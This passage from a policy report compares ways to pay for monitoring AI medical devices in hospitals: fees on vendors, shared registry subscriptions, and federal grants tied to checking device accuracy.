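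Vendors profit from the products, so there is a good case for charging them for monitoring. An annual fee of $10,000 on each of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list would raise about $16 million, over five times the $3 million award that started the national device surveillance system. The fee would be negligible for a large scanner manufacturer, but it would take more than 3% of revenue from a company with five customers paying $60,000 each. A fee for each hospital using the product would be fairer.

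Hospitals would pay some of the fee through higher prices, but it would spread the cost across every buyer of the product, including those that do no monitoring of their own. Congress would have to approve the fee, and legislators will have an occasion to consider it because the current law on device user fees expires at the end of September 2027. A fee on devices would raise nothing from most note-writing tools, which are among the fastest-growing products in hospitals.

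### Registry subscriptions

A registry can start without any new law if enough hospitals agree to pay. If it cost $2 million a year to run, each hospital would pay $20,000 with 100 members but only $2,000 with 1,000 members, so every hospital would prefer to join late. Publishing the faults the registry finds would give hospitals that never join its most valuable result for free, but sharing them only with members would leave patients elsewhere at risk.

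The survey figures suggest that hospitals in large systems would sign up first, which would add to the bias of voluntary membership. Vendors could pay their customers' subscriptions, perhaps as part of the licence. This would bring in smaller hospitals but make the registry depend on vendors' money.

### Public money

Finding a fault in a product helps every hospital that uses the product, whoever paid for the search. Markets tend to underpay for such benefits, which is the usual argument for public funding. The FDA has accepted this argument to some extent by contracting with ECRI to monitor AI devices. Price cites the World Health Organization's warning that monitoring with real-world data will need significant investment in collecting and labelling the data. He adds that once hospitals and vendors have built systems to share safety information, using them to share good results as well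 would cost little more.

Huang and colleagues propose a federal programme, mainly to help small and rural hospitals acquire AI. It would be like the HITECH Act of 2009, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. Funding adoption alone would increase the number of unmonitored products, so such a programme should make payment conditional on checking them, much as HITECH required hospitals to show that they used their records in specified ways.

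Small hospitals see too few cases to measure an AI tool's accuracy on their own. A grant would therefore help more if it paid a state hospital association or a larger nearby hospital to collect results from 20 of them, calculate one accuracy figure for the group, and tell each hospital when the number of cases the tool flags there changes.
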